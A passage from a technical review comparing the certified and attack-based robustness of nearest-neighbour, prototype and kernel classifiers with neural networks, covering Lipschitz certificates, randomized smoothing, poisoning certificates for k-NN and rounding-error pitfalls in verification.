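| 0 | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 1.5 | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| 2.0 | 76.3% | 78.8% |

One possible explanation is that Wang and colleagues used 1,000 randomly chosen test images, while the clean error of 3.1% suggests that Voráček and Hein used all 10,000. Another is that Wang and colleagues put no limits on pixel values.

Sampling alone probably doesn't explain the difference at radius 1.5. For 1,000 images drawn from these 10,000, a measured share near one half has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The 4.2-point difference is nearly three times that, and a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 samples. The 2.5-point difference at radius 2 is about two standard errors, so chance is a more plausible explanation there.

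Pixel limits can only lower the error, which fits the direction of the difference at both radii. For PNPC, the limits increased the mean bisector certificate by about 5%. If they increased every 1-NN distance by the same proportion, the error at radius 1.5 would equal the unrestricted error at a radius of about 1.42. Interpolating between the results of Wang and colleagues gives 48.3%, close to the reported 47.9%. The same calculation for radius 2 gives 73.4%, below the reported 76.3%. The estimated effect of pixel limits is therefore large enough to explain both differences, although the 5% comes from another classifier.

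The ℓ∞ results show the same pattern. At radius 0.1, Wang and colleagues found an exact error of 27.1% without pixel limits, while Voráček and Hein certified an error of at most 21.7% with pixel limits. But the clean errors were 3.4% and 3.1% respectively, so the experiments must have differed in some other way too.

Pixel limits are probably the main cause, with some contribution from sampling. Running the exact method on the same 1,000 images with and without the limits would measure the two effects separately.

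## Comparing these classifiers with neural networks

The robust accuracy of a Euclidean prototype classifier is known exactly at each radius. For most neural networks, it is known only to lie between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Comparing the prototype classifier's exact accuracy with only the network's certified accuracy therefore favours the prototype classifier, while comparing it with only the network's accuracy under attack favours the network.

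If a prototype classifier's robust accuracy is known exactly but a network's is only known to lie within an interval, the two can be ranked by robustness only if the exact value falls outside that interval. For example, if the prototype classifier's robust accuracy is 70% and the network's is between 60% and 80%, the prototype classifier has the better guarantee (70% versus 60%), but either could be more robust.

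### 1-NN and an ordinary network

Wang and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network, which has two layers of learned image filters followed by two ordinary layers. The attacker could make ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1.

| Data | Classifier | Clean error | Attack-based error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| MNIST | Network | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
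| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |

On unaltered MNIST images, the network makes about a third as many mistakes as 1-NN. At radius 0.1, the network does worse. The attack proves that its true robust error is at least 81.68%, compared with exactly 27.06% for 1-NN.

The proof holds even though the exact method for 1-NN did not enforce the limits on pixel values. If the attack on the network enforced those limits, enforcing them for 1-NN too could not raise its error. If the attack did not enforce them either, both numbers already refer to the same threat model.

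The network's certified error of 100% adds little information because the verification method is incomplete and certified none of the images. The network's true error could be anywhere between 81.68% and 100%. If the attack had found failures on only 20% of the images, the experiment could not have ranked the two classifiers, although the certified error would still have made the network look far worse.

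On Fashion-MNIST, 1-NN's advantage in robust error is 3.6 percentage points, but its clean error is 14 points higher. This advantage would be statistically significant if both robust errors were measured on 10,000 test images, but not if they were measured on 1,000.

Wang and colleagues describe the network's layers but not its training. Its high error under attack suggests that it was trained on unaltered images. When Mao and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on MNIST images attacked within the same radius, its error under attack was about 1%.

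Their best certified network at this radius used a training method called TAPS. It applies simple interval bounds to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, so that the bounds' overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. The network has a clean error of 0.84% and a robust error between 1.42% and 1.48%. Even under the worst allowed changes, it makes fewer than half as many mistakes as 1-NN makes on unaltered images. So 1-NN can be more robust than an undefended network, as the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows, but a network trained for robustness can do much better.

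Prototypes trained for ℓ∞ robustness are more robust than 1-NN but less robust than these networks. On MNIST, Voráček and Hein report a robust accuracy of 93.5% at radius 0.1 and at most 81.0% at radius 0.3 for the ℓ∞ version of GLVQ. The TAPS networks have certified accuracies of 98.5% and 94.0% at the same radii. It is unclear whether GLVQ is more or less robust than some older networks. For example, a 2019 network trained to be easier to verify has a robust accuracy between 80.7% and 92.1% at radius 0.3, and GLVQ's whole interval lies inside that range.

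### PNPC and networks with ℓ2 certificates

Under ℓ2, prototypes compare better. Voráček and Hein set PNPC, their trained prototype classifier, against five networks with deterministic certificates. Four of the five rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the network's scores never change by more than L times the size of the change to the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting ℓ2 certificate as

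(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

With scores of 2.0 and 0.6 and L = 1, the certificate is 0.99. The smallest valid L is usually unknown, but the product of the individual layers' constants is always valid. For three layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is 8 and the certificate falls to 0.12, even if the network as a whole never amplifies an input change by a factor close to 8.

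The hypothesis margin is a certificate of this kind. If each class's score is the negative distance to its nearest prototype, moving the input by r changes each score by at most r, so any two scores together have a Lipschitz constant of at most √2. The formula then gives a certified radius of (d⁻ − d⁺)/2, which is the hypothesis margin. On MNIST at radius 1.58, the margin certified only about half of GLVQ's exact robust accuracy, and the Lipschitz certificates of networks could be similarly loose.

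The table gives the accuracies of PNPC and the five networks on MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

| Classifier | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Order relative to PNPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% | |
| GloRob | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% | Open |
| OrthConv | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% | Open |
| LocLip | 96.3% | 55.8% | 78.2% | Open |
| BCP | 92.4% | 47.9% | 64.7% | Less robust |
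| CAP | 88.1% | 44.5% | 67.9% | Less robust |

PNPC's exact accuracy is higher than every network's certified accuracy, so Voráček and Hein are right that it has the best guarantee of the six. But if all the figures cover the same test images, they prove only that PNPC is more robust than BCP and CAP, because its 73.0% lies inside the intervals of the other three networks.

A slightly stronger attack might settle the comparison with OrthConv, since it would need to find failures on just over 2.5% more of the images. Showing that the networks are more robust would require much better certificates. For example, GloRob's certified accuracy would have to rise by more than ten points.

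The three networks, GloRob, OrthConv and LocLip, may be more robust than PNPC. On GLVQ at the same radius, the attack underestimated the true error by less than one percentage point. If the attacks on the networks were as accurate, all three would have a higher robust accuracy than PNPC. This is only a guess, because an attack's accuracy on one classifier is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

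In the same table, 1-NN ranks well below most of these networks. Its exact accuracy of 47.3% is at least 8.5 points below the certified accuracies of GloRob, OrthConv and LocLip, and 0.6 points below BCP's. CAP is the only network whose interval contains 1-NN's accuracy.

### Several norms at once

Voráček and Hein also compared PNPC with MMR-Universal, a network that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein trained in 2020 to have certificates under several norms. The following robust accuracies are for MNIST.

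| Attacker | PNPC, exact | MMR-Universal | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius 1 | 96.2% | 79.2–93.6% | PNPC |
| ℓ2, radius 0.3 | 95.6% | 89.6–93.8% | PNPC |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.1 | 85.8% | 87.6% | MMR-Universal |
| Any of the three | 85.8% | 79.2–87.6% | Open |

Voráček and Hein report that PNPC beats the network against the combined attacker, because PNPC's accuracy of 85.8% is well above the network's certified 79.2%. However, the network's true accuracy against this attacker could be as high as 87.6%. The network has the same certified accuracy under ℓ1 alone, where the interval for its true accuracy is over 14 points wide, so the ℓ1 certificate may be the reason the combined figure is low.

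Under ℓ1, even ordinary 1-NN is more robust than this network. At radius 1, 1-NN has a certified accuracy of 95.0%, while the network's accuracy under attack is 93.6%.

### Randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches to ℓ2 certification. A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the network that labels the copies. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) note in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* that smoothing works with many kinds of model. Because smoothing needs only a model's labels, it could also be applied to a 1-NN classifier.

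The certified distance is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the size of the noise and p is the probability of the winning label. Sampling can never show that p equals 1, so the distance has a maximum. Suppose all n noisy copies receive the same label and the accepted chance of a false certificate is α. A label with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so the method can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below α. This gives a lower bound on p of

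α^(1/n).

With the settings of Cohen and colleagues, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993 and the maximum certified distance is 3.81σ. Making false certificates a thousand times rarer reduces the maximum only to 3.64σ. With the same noise and α = 0.001, certifying a distance of 4σ requires about 220,000 copies that all agree, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

This limit explains a result in Voráček and Hein's comparison. They list the following MNIST accuracies for two smoothed networks that Jongheon Jeong and colleagues developed in 2021.

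| Classifier | Clean | ℓ2 radius 1.5 | ℓ2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, σ = 0.5 | 98.7% | 81.8% certified | 0% certified |
| Smoothed, σ = 1 | 93.7% | 62.7% certified | 44.9% certified |
| PNPC | 97.3% | 75.5% exact | 56.1% exact |

With σ = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 samples, the largest possible certificate is 1.91, so certified accuracy at radius 2 is zero however robust the classifier is. This doesn't show that an attacker could fool the classifier at that radius. Doubling σ raises the maximum to 3.81, but the extra noise makes the digits harder to recognise and lowers clean accuracy by five points.

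At radius 1.5, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 is almost certainly more robust than PNPC. It leads by 6.3 points, and a 0.1% failure rate would inflate its certified accuracy by at most 0.1 points on average. At radius 2, PNPC has a better guarantee than either smoothed classifier. This does not prove that PNPC is more robust, because the comparison gives no upper limit on the smoothed classifiers' robust accuracy other than their clean accuracy.

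Smoothing also takes far more computation, because the network must process every noisy copy of the input. Brau and colleagues emphasise that a Lipschitz network produces its label and certificate in one pass.

### Networks in 2025 and 2026

For networks trained to be certifiable, the gap between the two bounds is now often small. The table gives the highest certified accuracies for three ℓ∞ threat models in a benchmark that Mao and colleagues published at a 2025 conference.

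| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | TAPS | 99.2% | 98.52% | 98.58% | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.6% | 93.95% | 94.66% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 35.41% | 36.02% | 0.61 |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, the gap is still a few points, even for the 2026 AD-CERT network of Melis and colleagues (3.2 points).

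A small gap between certified and attack-based error means that the robust accuracy is known precisely, but that accuracy can still be low. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified network fails on almost two thirds of the images. Networks trained only to resist attacks appear much better. *VanillaBench* (2026) covers robust networks with clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and reports accuracies of 27% to 64% for them under AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists with robust accuracies of 43.2% to 70.7%.

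The highest of these figures, 70.7%, is 35 points above the best certified accuracy in the benchmark. The two figures come from different networks, so the difference is not the gap between attack-based and certified accuracy for either one. The first network may be twice as robust as the second, but 70.7% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. On the same CIFAR-10 task, a network that Mao and colleagues trained on attacked images with a method called EDAC reached 42.5% under attack, but it has no useful certificate.

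Under ℓ2, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve ℓ2 distances. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is then at most 1, without the large overestimate that comes from multiplying loose bounds for each layer. Earlier methods computed an orthogonal matrix from other parameters at every step, while LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly, which makes larger networks practical.

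LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 61.4% for a network from 2021. Enlarging the network further without more data reduced its certified accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added synthetic training images from a generative model, a network with 512 million parameters reached 81.7%. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, so its true robust accuracy is between 81.7% and 92.7%.

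The prototype classifiers do much worse on this task. PNPC's exact robust accuracy at the same radius is 41.9%, and GTLVQ's is at most 51.0%. LipNeXt's certified robust accuracy is higher than GTLVQ's accuracy on unaltered images, which is 59.5%. Voráček and Hein's MNIST comparison dates from 2022, so newer Lipschitz networks may now have better guarantees than PNPC on MNIST too.

Larger image datasets remain difficult for certified networks. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. A version trained for radius 1 has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

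### The cost of comparing pixels

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, which limits any classifier that compares images pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 version of GLVQ labels only 48.6% of unaltered images correctly, so even a perfect certificate couldn't raise its robust accuracy above that. Mao and colleagues' standard network labels 91.3% of unaltered images correctly.

Pixel distance works fairly well on MNIST because the digits are centred on a plain background. In photographs, it often has little to do with what the image shows. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same, but every pixel has changed by the largest possible amount. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue for 1-NN only on simple data.

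Voráček and Hein reduce this disadvantage by changing the distance. Their perceptual version of PNPC uses LPIPS, the Euclidean distance between two images' internal features in a fixed neural network. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does, and the bisector certificates still apply because it is Euclidean in feature space.

This classifier has a clean accuracy of 80.3% on CIFAR-10. Against changes of limited LPIPS size, its robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. A much larger network that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained against perceptual attacks has a clean accuracy of 71.6% and a robust accuracy of at most 9.8%. The prototypes are therefore more robust under this threat model, although the bounds on their robust accuracy are 30 points apart. The certificate must also cover feature vectors that no real image produces, which may explain part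 of this gap.

### Kernel machines

A November 2026 study compares neural networks with another family of classifiers that rely on distances to training examples. A kernel machine gives each class the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a training example, αᵢ is a learned weight for that class, and K is a kernel, a measure of similarity. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), where the length scale σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The smoothed copy of 1-NN that attackers use as a substitute works in the same way, with fixed weights instead of learned ones.

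Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, conclude that kernel machines are more robust than networks with standard training and sometimes about as robust as networks trained on attacked images. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with a logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 40/255, while a small convolutional network trained on attacked images kept 28.0%. The kernel machine had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models.

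They also estimated the smallest adversarial change for individual images. They would have preferred certificates, but these are hard to compute for networks, and for kernel machines because of their non-convex decision boundaries. The decision regions of 1-NN can also be non-convex, but they are made up of flat-walled cells, which the exact method for 1-NN relies on. A Gaussian kernel machine has no such cells, and its boundary is generally curved.

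Yadav and colleagues instead used bisection to find the smallest radius at which a gradient attack from AutoAttack succeeded. They tested 388 Fashion-MNIST images that every model classified correctly. For each image, they divided the kernel machine's radius by the other model's. The median ratio was above 1 even for networks trained to resist changes of up to 8/255.

Each of these distances is only an upper bound, so their ratio could be too high or too low. Suppose the true distance is 0.05 for both models, and the attack overestimates it by 10% for the network and by 60% for the kernel machine. The estimates are then 0.055 and 0.08, which makes the kernel machine look 45% more robust even though the two are equal. The accuracies under attack are also only upper bounds, so without a certified accuracy for the kernel machine, they don't prove that it is more robust than any of the networks.

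Yadav and colleagues list as a limitation that their main attacks were designed for neural networks, and so may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider a large overestimate unlikely, because a kernel machine's loss should be smooth enough for a gradient attack to work well. To check, they ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient by testing small random changes. It did no better than the ordinary gradient attacks on most models, but it did much better on classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features, so the gradient attacks had overestimated those classifiers' robustness.

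Their finding that kernel machines with a smaller length scale appeared more robust also calls for caution. A smaller length scale can flatten the scores between training examples, which weakens the gradient, as it does for the smoothed copy of 1-NN. SPSA may not detect this, because it too needs small changes to the input to measurably change the loss.

The exact method for 1-NN can be used to test the attack. A Gaussian kernel machine that gives every training example the same weight for its own class behaves more like 1-NN as its length scale shrinks. Researchers could attack such machines at several length scales and compare the results with 1-NN's exact distances on the same images. If the attack's distances rose far above the exact ones at small length scales, at least part of the apparent robustness would come from the attack's failure to find smaller perturbations.

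## What a certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to one classifier, one set of allowed changes and one way of measuring them. A proof about changes to pixels no longer applies if a developer adds a neural network that processes the image before it is compared with the prototypes, if the attacker alters the training data instead of the input, or if the deployed program uses a faster, approximate neighbour search.

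### Distances between learned features

Pixel distance works poorly on photographs, so many prototype classifiers first pass the image through a neural network φ and compare the features it outputs with prototypes in the same feature space. The hypothesis margin is still a valid certificate there, but it covers changes in the features, not in the pixels. If an image has a margin of 0.5 in feature space and the network multiplies distances by 100 in some direction, a pixel change of size 0.005 in that direction moves the features by 0.5, which may be enough to change the label.

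Khan and colleagues connect the two spaces with a short theorem. Suppose the final classifier gives the same label to every feature vector within distance r of φ(x), and the network stretches distances from x by a factor of at most L:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every input y.

Then the whole classifier gives the same label to every input within r/L of x. If ‖x − y‖ ≤ r/L, the features of y are at most L × r/L = r away from φ(x), so the final classifier gives y the same label as x. In the example, r/L is 0.5/100, or 0.005.

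A small L is not enough to make a classifier robust. Dividing every feature by ten divides both L and the margin r by ten, so r/L stays the same. A network that maps every image to the same point has L = 0 but cannot tell classes apart.

For r/L to be a certificate, L must be a proved upper bound, as it is for the certified Lipschitz networks described earlier.

### Training for a small Lipschitz constant

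Khan and colleagues encourage a small L during training but don't prove a bound. Their penalty, the Lipschitz loss, compares each training image xᵢ with a noisy copy yᵢ:

max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)‖² − L²‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²).

The penalty is zero if the network stretches the distance between that pair by a factor of at most L, which they set to 0.032. They tested six models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Each model combines a network, trained either with or without the penalty, and one of three final classifiers: a linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM) or GLVQ with one prototype per class.

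GLVQ with the penalty kept about 53% accuracy on MNIST under the 40-step attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.20. All the models trained without the penalty had fallen to almost zero at that radius. The next table compares GLVQ without and with the penalty. The distances are the mean ℓ2 changes that the Carlini–Wagner attack needed, and the last column is the share of sampled pairs that the penalised network stretched by more than 0.032.

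| Data | Clean accuracy | Attack distance | Pairs over the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% → 98.1% | 1.57 → 2.93 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% → 76.5% | 0.194 → 0.194 | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4% → 67.2% | 0.387 → 0.414 | 55% |

Khan and colleagues call their robustness results empirical because the networks violate the target so often. A stronger penalty reduces the violations but can greatly lower clean accuracy. With ten times the weight on the penalty, 4% of pairs still exceeded the target on MNIST and 13% on Imagenette, where clean accuracy fell to 31%.

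Even a violation rate of zero would not prove the bound, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. In a space of 784 pixels, a random change typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction. A network that scaled distances by a factor of 0.5 in one direction and ignored all the others would typically scale the distance between random pairs by about 0.018. Most pairs would meet the target of 0.032, but an attacker could choose the direction where the factor is 0.5.

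The theorem also gives a radius in ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ change of 0.20 to an MNIST image can have an ℓ2 size of up to 5.6. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded with a mean ℓ2 change of 2.93, so even an exact ℓ2 certificate would be too small to cover this ℓ∞ radius for a typical image. The 53% is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, with no useful lower bound.

### Attacks on deep k-nearest neighbours

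Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed a different defence based on learned features in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). Their classifier searches for an input's neighbours at every layer of a network and combines the neighbours' labels. On MNIST images altered by a single-step gradient attack of size 0.25, the classifier was 54.9% accurate, compared with 27.1% for the network alone.

The deep k-nearest-neighbour defence looked much weaker once Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, designed an attack for it. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, the classifier kept 88.9% accuracy under an earlier attack by Papernot and McDaniel, which tried to match the first-layer features of one image from another class. Accuracy fell to 17.4% under Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, which uses a smooth approximation of the vote to move the features at all layers towards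 a group of wrong-class examples. The true robust accuracy may be lower still, since they improved this attack a year later.

Deep k-NN also gives each prediction a credibility score, which should be low for adversarial images. In one ℓ2 test, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and the adversarial images had a mean credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that the score can't filter out their attacks without significantly reducing accuracy on clean images.

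*AdvKnn* (2019) describes another attack, which replaces the neighbour vote with a trainable, differentiable approximation. It too found ordinary and deep k-NN vulnerable to small changes. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, deep k-NN has poor robustness with a standard network, and that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy gets much worse in deeper layers. The composition theorem suggests a possible reason, since each extra layer can stretch distances further.

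### A certificate in perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein's perceptual classifier has a certificate in feature space because its threat model limits the LPIPS distance, not the size of the pixel change. The following table repeats its LPIPS results on CIFAR-10 and adds its accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks.

| Test | Accuracy | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 80.3% | Exact clean accuracy on the test set |
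| LPIPS, certified | 40.5% | Robust accuracy is at least this high |
| LPIPS, attacked | 70.3% | Robust accuracy is at most this high |
| ℓ∞ 1/255, attacked | 49% | Robust accuracy is at most this high |
| ℓ∞ 2/255, attacked | 23% | Robust accuracy is at most this high |
| ℓ∞ 8/255, attacked | 0% | Robust accuracy is zero, apart from rounding |

Robust accuracy can't be negative, so a result of 0% under attack is exact. Even images with an LPIPS certificate can be misclassified after an ℓ∞ change of 8/255. The certificates can still be correct if all these harmful changes are larger in LPIPS than the certified radius. A faint change to the pixels can therefore be large in LPIPS. This is the stretching problem again, because LPIPS takes its features from AlexNet, an ordinary image network.

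Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues found earlier that training against LPIPS attacks also made networks somewhat robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Voráček and Hein did not find the same for their prototypes, and they leave open whether LPIPS robustness carries over in general.

The LPIPS certificate uses two constraints on the features. LPIPS scales the feature vector at each position in the image to a fixed length, and none of the features is negative. Feature vectors therefore lie on parts of spheres, and the nearest point on the bisector between two prototypes may not be a possible feature vector. Suppose the right-class prototype is at (1, 0), the wrong-class one is at (0, 1), and the input coincides with the right-class prototype. The nearest point on the bisector is (0.5, 0.5), at distance 0.707, but its length is not 1. The nearest point on the bisector with length 1 is (0.707, 0.707), at distance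 0.765. Using these constraints greatly improved the certified accuracy.

### When classes overlap

Some robust error may be unavoidable for any classifier. Suppose two inputs with different labels are at most 2ε apart. An attacker with radius ε can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier can give only one label, so it fails on at least one.

For example, suppose one class is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and another over the interval from 1 to 2. The best classifier puts its boundary at 1 and has a clean error of zero. At radius 0.1, a perturbation can move any input between 0.9 and 1.1 to the boundary, so the robust error is 10%. No other boundary does better, because we can pair inputs that are 0.2 apart on either side of 1, and any classifier must fail on at least one input in each pair.

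Zhang and Sun study this limit through the Bayes error, the lowest clean error that any classifier can achieve when some inputs have uncertain labels. A classifier that is robust on an input is still right after a random shift within the radius. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly shifted inputs. Shifting the inputs blends the classes, and Zhang and Sun prove that this can't reduce the Bayes error. On one synthetic data set, the Bayes error rose from 5.4% to 9.7% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15.

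By one calculation, no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The published results fit this limit. The AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 65.2%. The network trained on attacked images in Mao and colleagues' benchmark has 72.4% accuracy under attack, but its true robust accuracy may be below the limit.

Even so, 67.49% is an estimate, not a proved limit. Zhang and Sun had to estimate each class's distribution from a sample of images, which is very difficult with 3,072 pixel values per image. Their formula also goes further than the argument about random shifts, because it averages over inputs that have already been shifted and then requires them to be robust to another change of the same size. Suppose one class lies between 0 and 0.89, the other between 1.11 and 2, and the radius is 0.1. A boundary at 1 gives a robust error of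 zero, but the formula gives an unavoidable error of about 1.8%.

Against the common objection that real image classes are well separated, Zhang and Sun argue that photographs lose information and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. The disagreement shows that many labels are uncertain, but not that images of different classes lie within 4/255 of each other. The limit also applies to the population rather than to a fixed test set. On a test set with one label per image, a classifier could in principle have no robust error if all images with different labels were more than 2ε apart.

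### When the right label changes

A certificate can also cover too large a radius, because it guarantees that the classifier's output stays the same even if the altered image really belongs to another class.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested an MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered 100 test images within the radius to make them look like other digits, then asked people to label the results. They made some of the alterations by hand and others with an automated method, which searched for a similar image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it to guide the change.

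| ℓ∞ radius | Method | People changed their label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

At radius 0.4, the network agreed with people on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they relied on the assumption that no change within the radius alters the right label. MNIST comparisons at radii of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore need care. PNPC is provably better than GLVQ at keeping its label at 0.4, but keeping it is often wrong at that radius.

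A better distance would help. A perfect one would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so 1-NN would need only one example per class to classify every image correctly. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect distance is as hard as the classification problem itself.

### Altered training data

The certificates so far assume that the attacker does not change the training data. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) certifies k-NN against an attacker who may add, remove or modify training examples but can't change the test input in response to the classifier.

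Let s₁ be the number of votes for the winning label and s₂ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, each altered example takes one vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The label therefore can't change as long as the number of altered examples is at most

⌈(s₁ − s₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If 3,000 of 5,000 neighbours vote for one label and 1,000 for the next, the prediction is safe against 999 altered examples. The formula allows one more in some cases where the tie-breaking rule favours the winner.

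For 1-NN, the same formula gives zero. An attacker can always change the prediction by adding a wrongly labelled copy of the test input, even if that input has a large certified distance. Different classifiers therefore do well under the two kinds of certificate. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 in their main experiments and found that a smaller k gives better clean accuracy but makes certified accuracy fall faster as the attacker alters more examples.

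On CIFAR-10 with 500 altered examples, using features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, improved the certified accuracy of k-NN by 43.0%. This result assumes that nobody had tampered with CLIP's own training data.

Data poisoning also has equivalents of certificates and attacks. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) first tries to prove the prediction is safe, then searches the remaining cases for a set of training examples whose removal changes it. Its analysis covers the learning phase as well as the final vote.

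### Rounding errors

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A program can therefore classify an input differently from the mathematical rule in the proof.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, show that rounding can invalidate even an exact certificate. For a linear classifier, as for a classifier with two Euclidean prototypes, the certificate is the distance to a hyperplane. They moved each input almost exactly as far as its certificate allowed, then tried many tiny variations to exploit the rounding. This changed the label for more than half the inputs of random linear classifiers and up to 23% for a linear SVM on MNIST. They calculated the size of each change to the input in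 ordinary rounded arithmetic. When they required the true size to be within the certificate, the attack still worked, but less often.

The attack works at the edge of each input's own certificate, so this doesn't mean that a certified error at a fixed radius is wrong by 23 percentage points. At a radius of 1.5, for example, a tiny rounding error matters for an input with a certificate of 1.5000001, but not for one with a certificate of 1.6.

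Rounding error depends on the data and the model, so subtracting a small safety margin from every certificate is not a general solution. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest values each result could have.

More accurate certification software can still issue false certificates if the classifier itself rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and is formally proven correct. For three normally trained 32-bit networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the standard radii found none among ordinary test images.

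The risk is greater if an attacker can choose the network's weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, then adjusted the next layer to cancel the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail in the network's calculations. The network was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For at least 24 of those images, the network gave a different label to another image within the radius. The same method exposed 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

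Murray solves this by calculating how far rounding could move the network's outputs anywhere within the radius, and requiring a correspondingly larger margin. The calculation has to match the deployed program. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the calculations and behave differently once deployed, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

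### Approximate neighbour search

A classifier that uses approximate search can return a wrong label even within the certified radius if the search misses the nearest points of the right class. Large systems often use approximate search because comparing an input with every stored example can be slow. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, uses a random rule that tends to put nearby points in the same group, then searches only the groups that match the input. Sitawarin and Wagner used this method for their deep k-NN and exact search for their ordinary k-NN.

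A low average failure rate gives little protection against an attacker. Hashing finds a close neighbour with high probability for any input chosen in advance, but an attacker can choose each input after seeing the previous answers. Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, prove that such an attacker can be exponentially faster than random sampling at finding an input for which the search fails. Their result applies to strings of bits, under mild assumptions about the stored points.

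Even a successful approximate search can change the label. Suppose the search may return any point up to c times as far away as the nearest one. In the proof of the hypothesis margin, the limit of d⁺ + r on the distance to the right class then becomes c(d⁺ + r), so the label is safe if

r < (d⁻ − c d⁺) / (1 + c).

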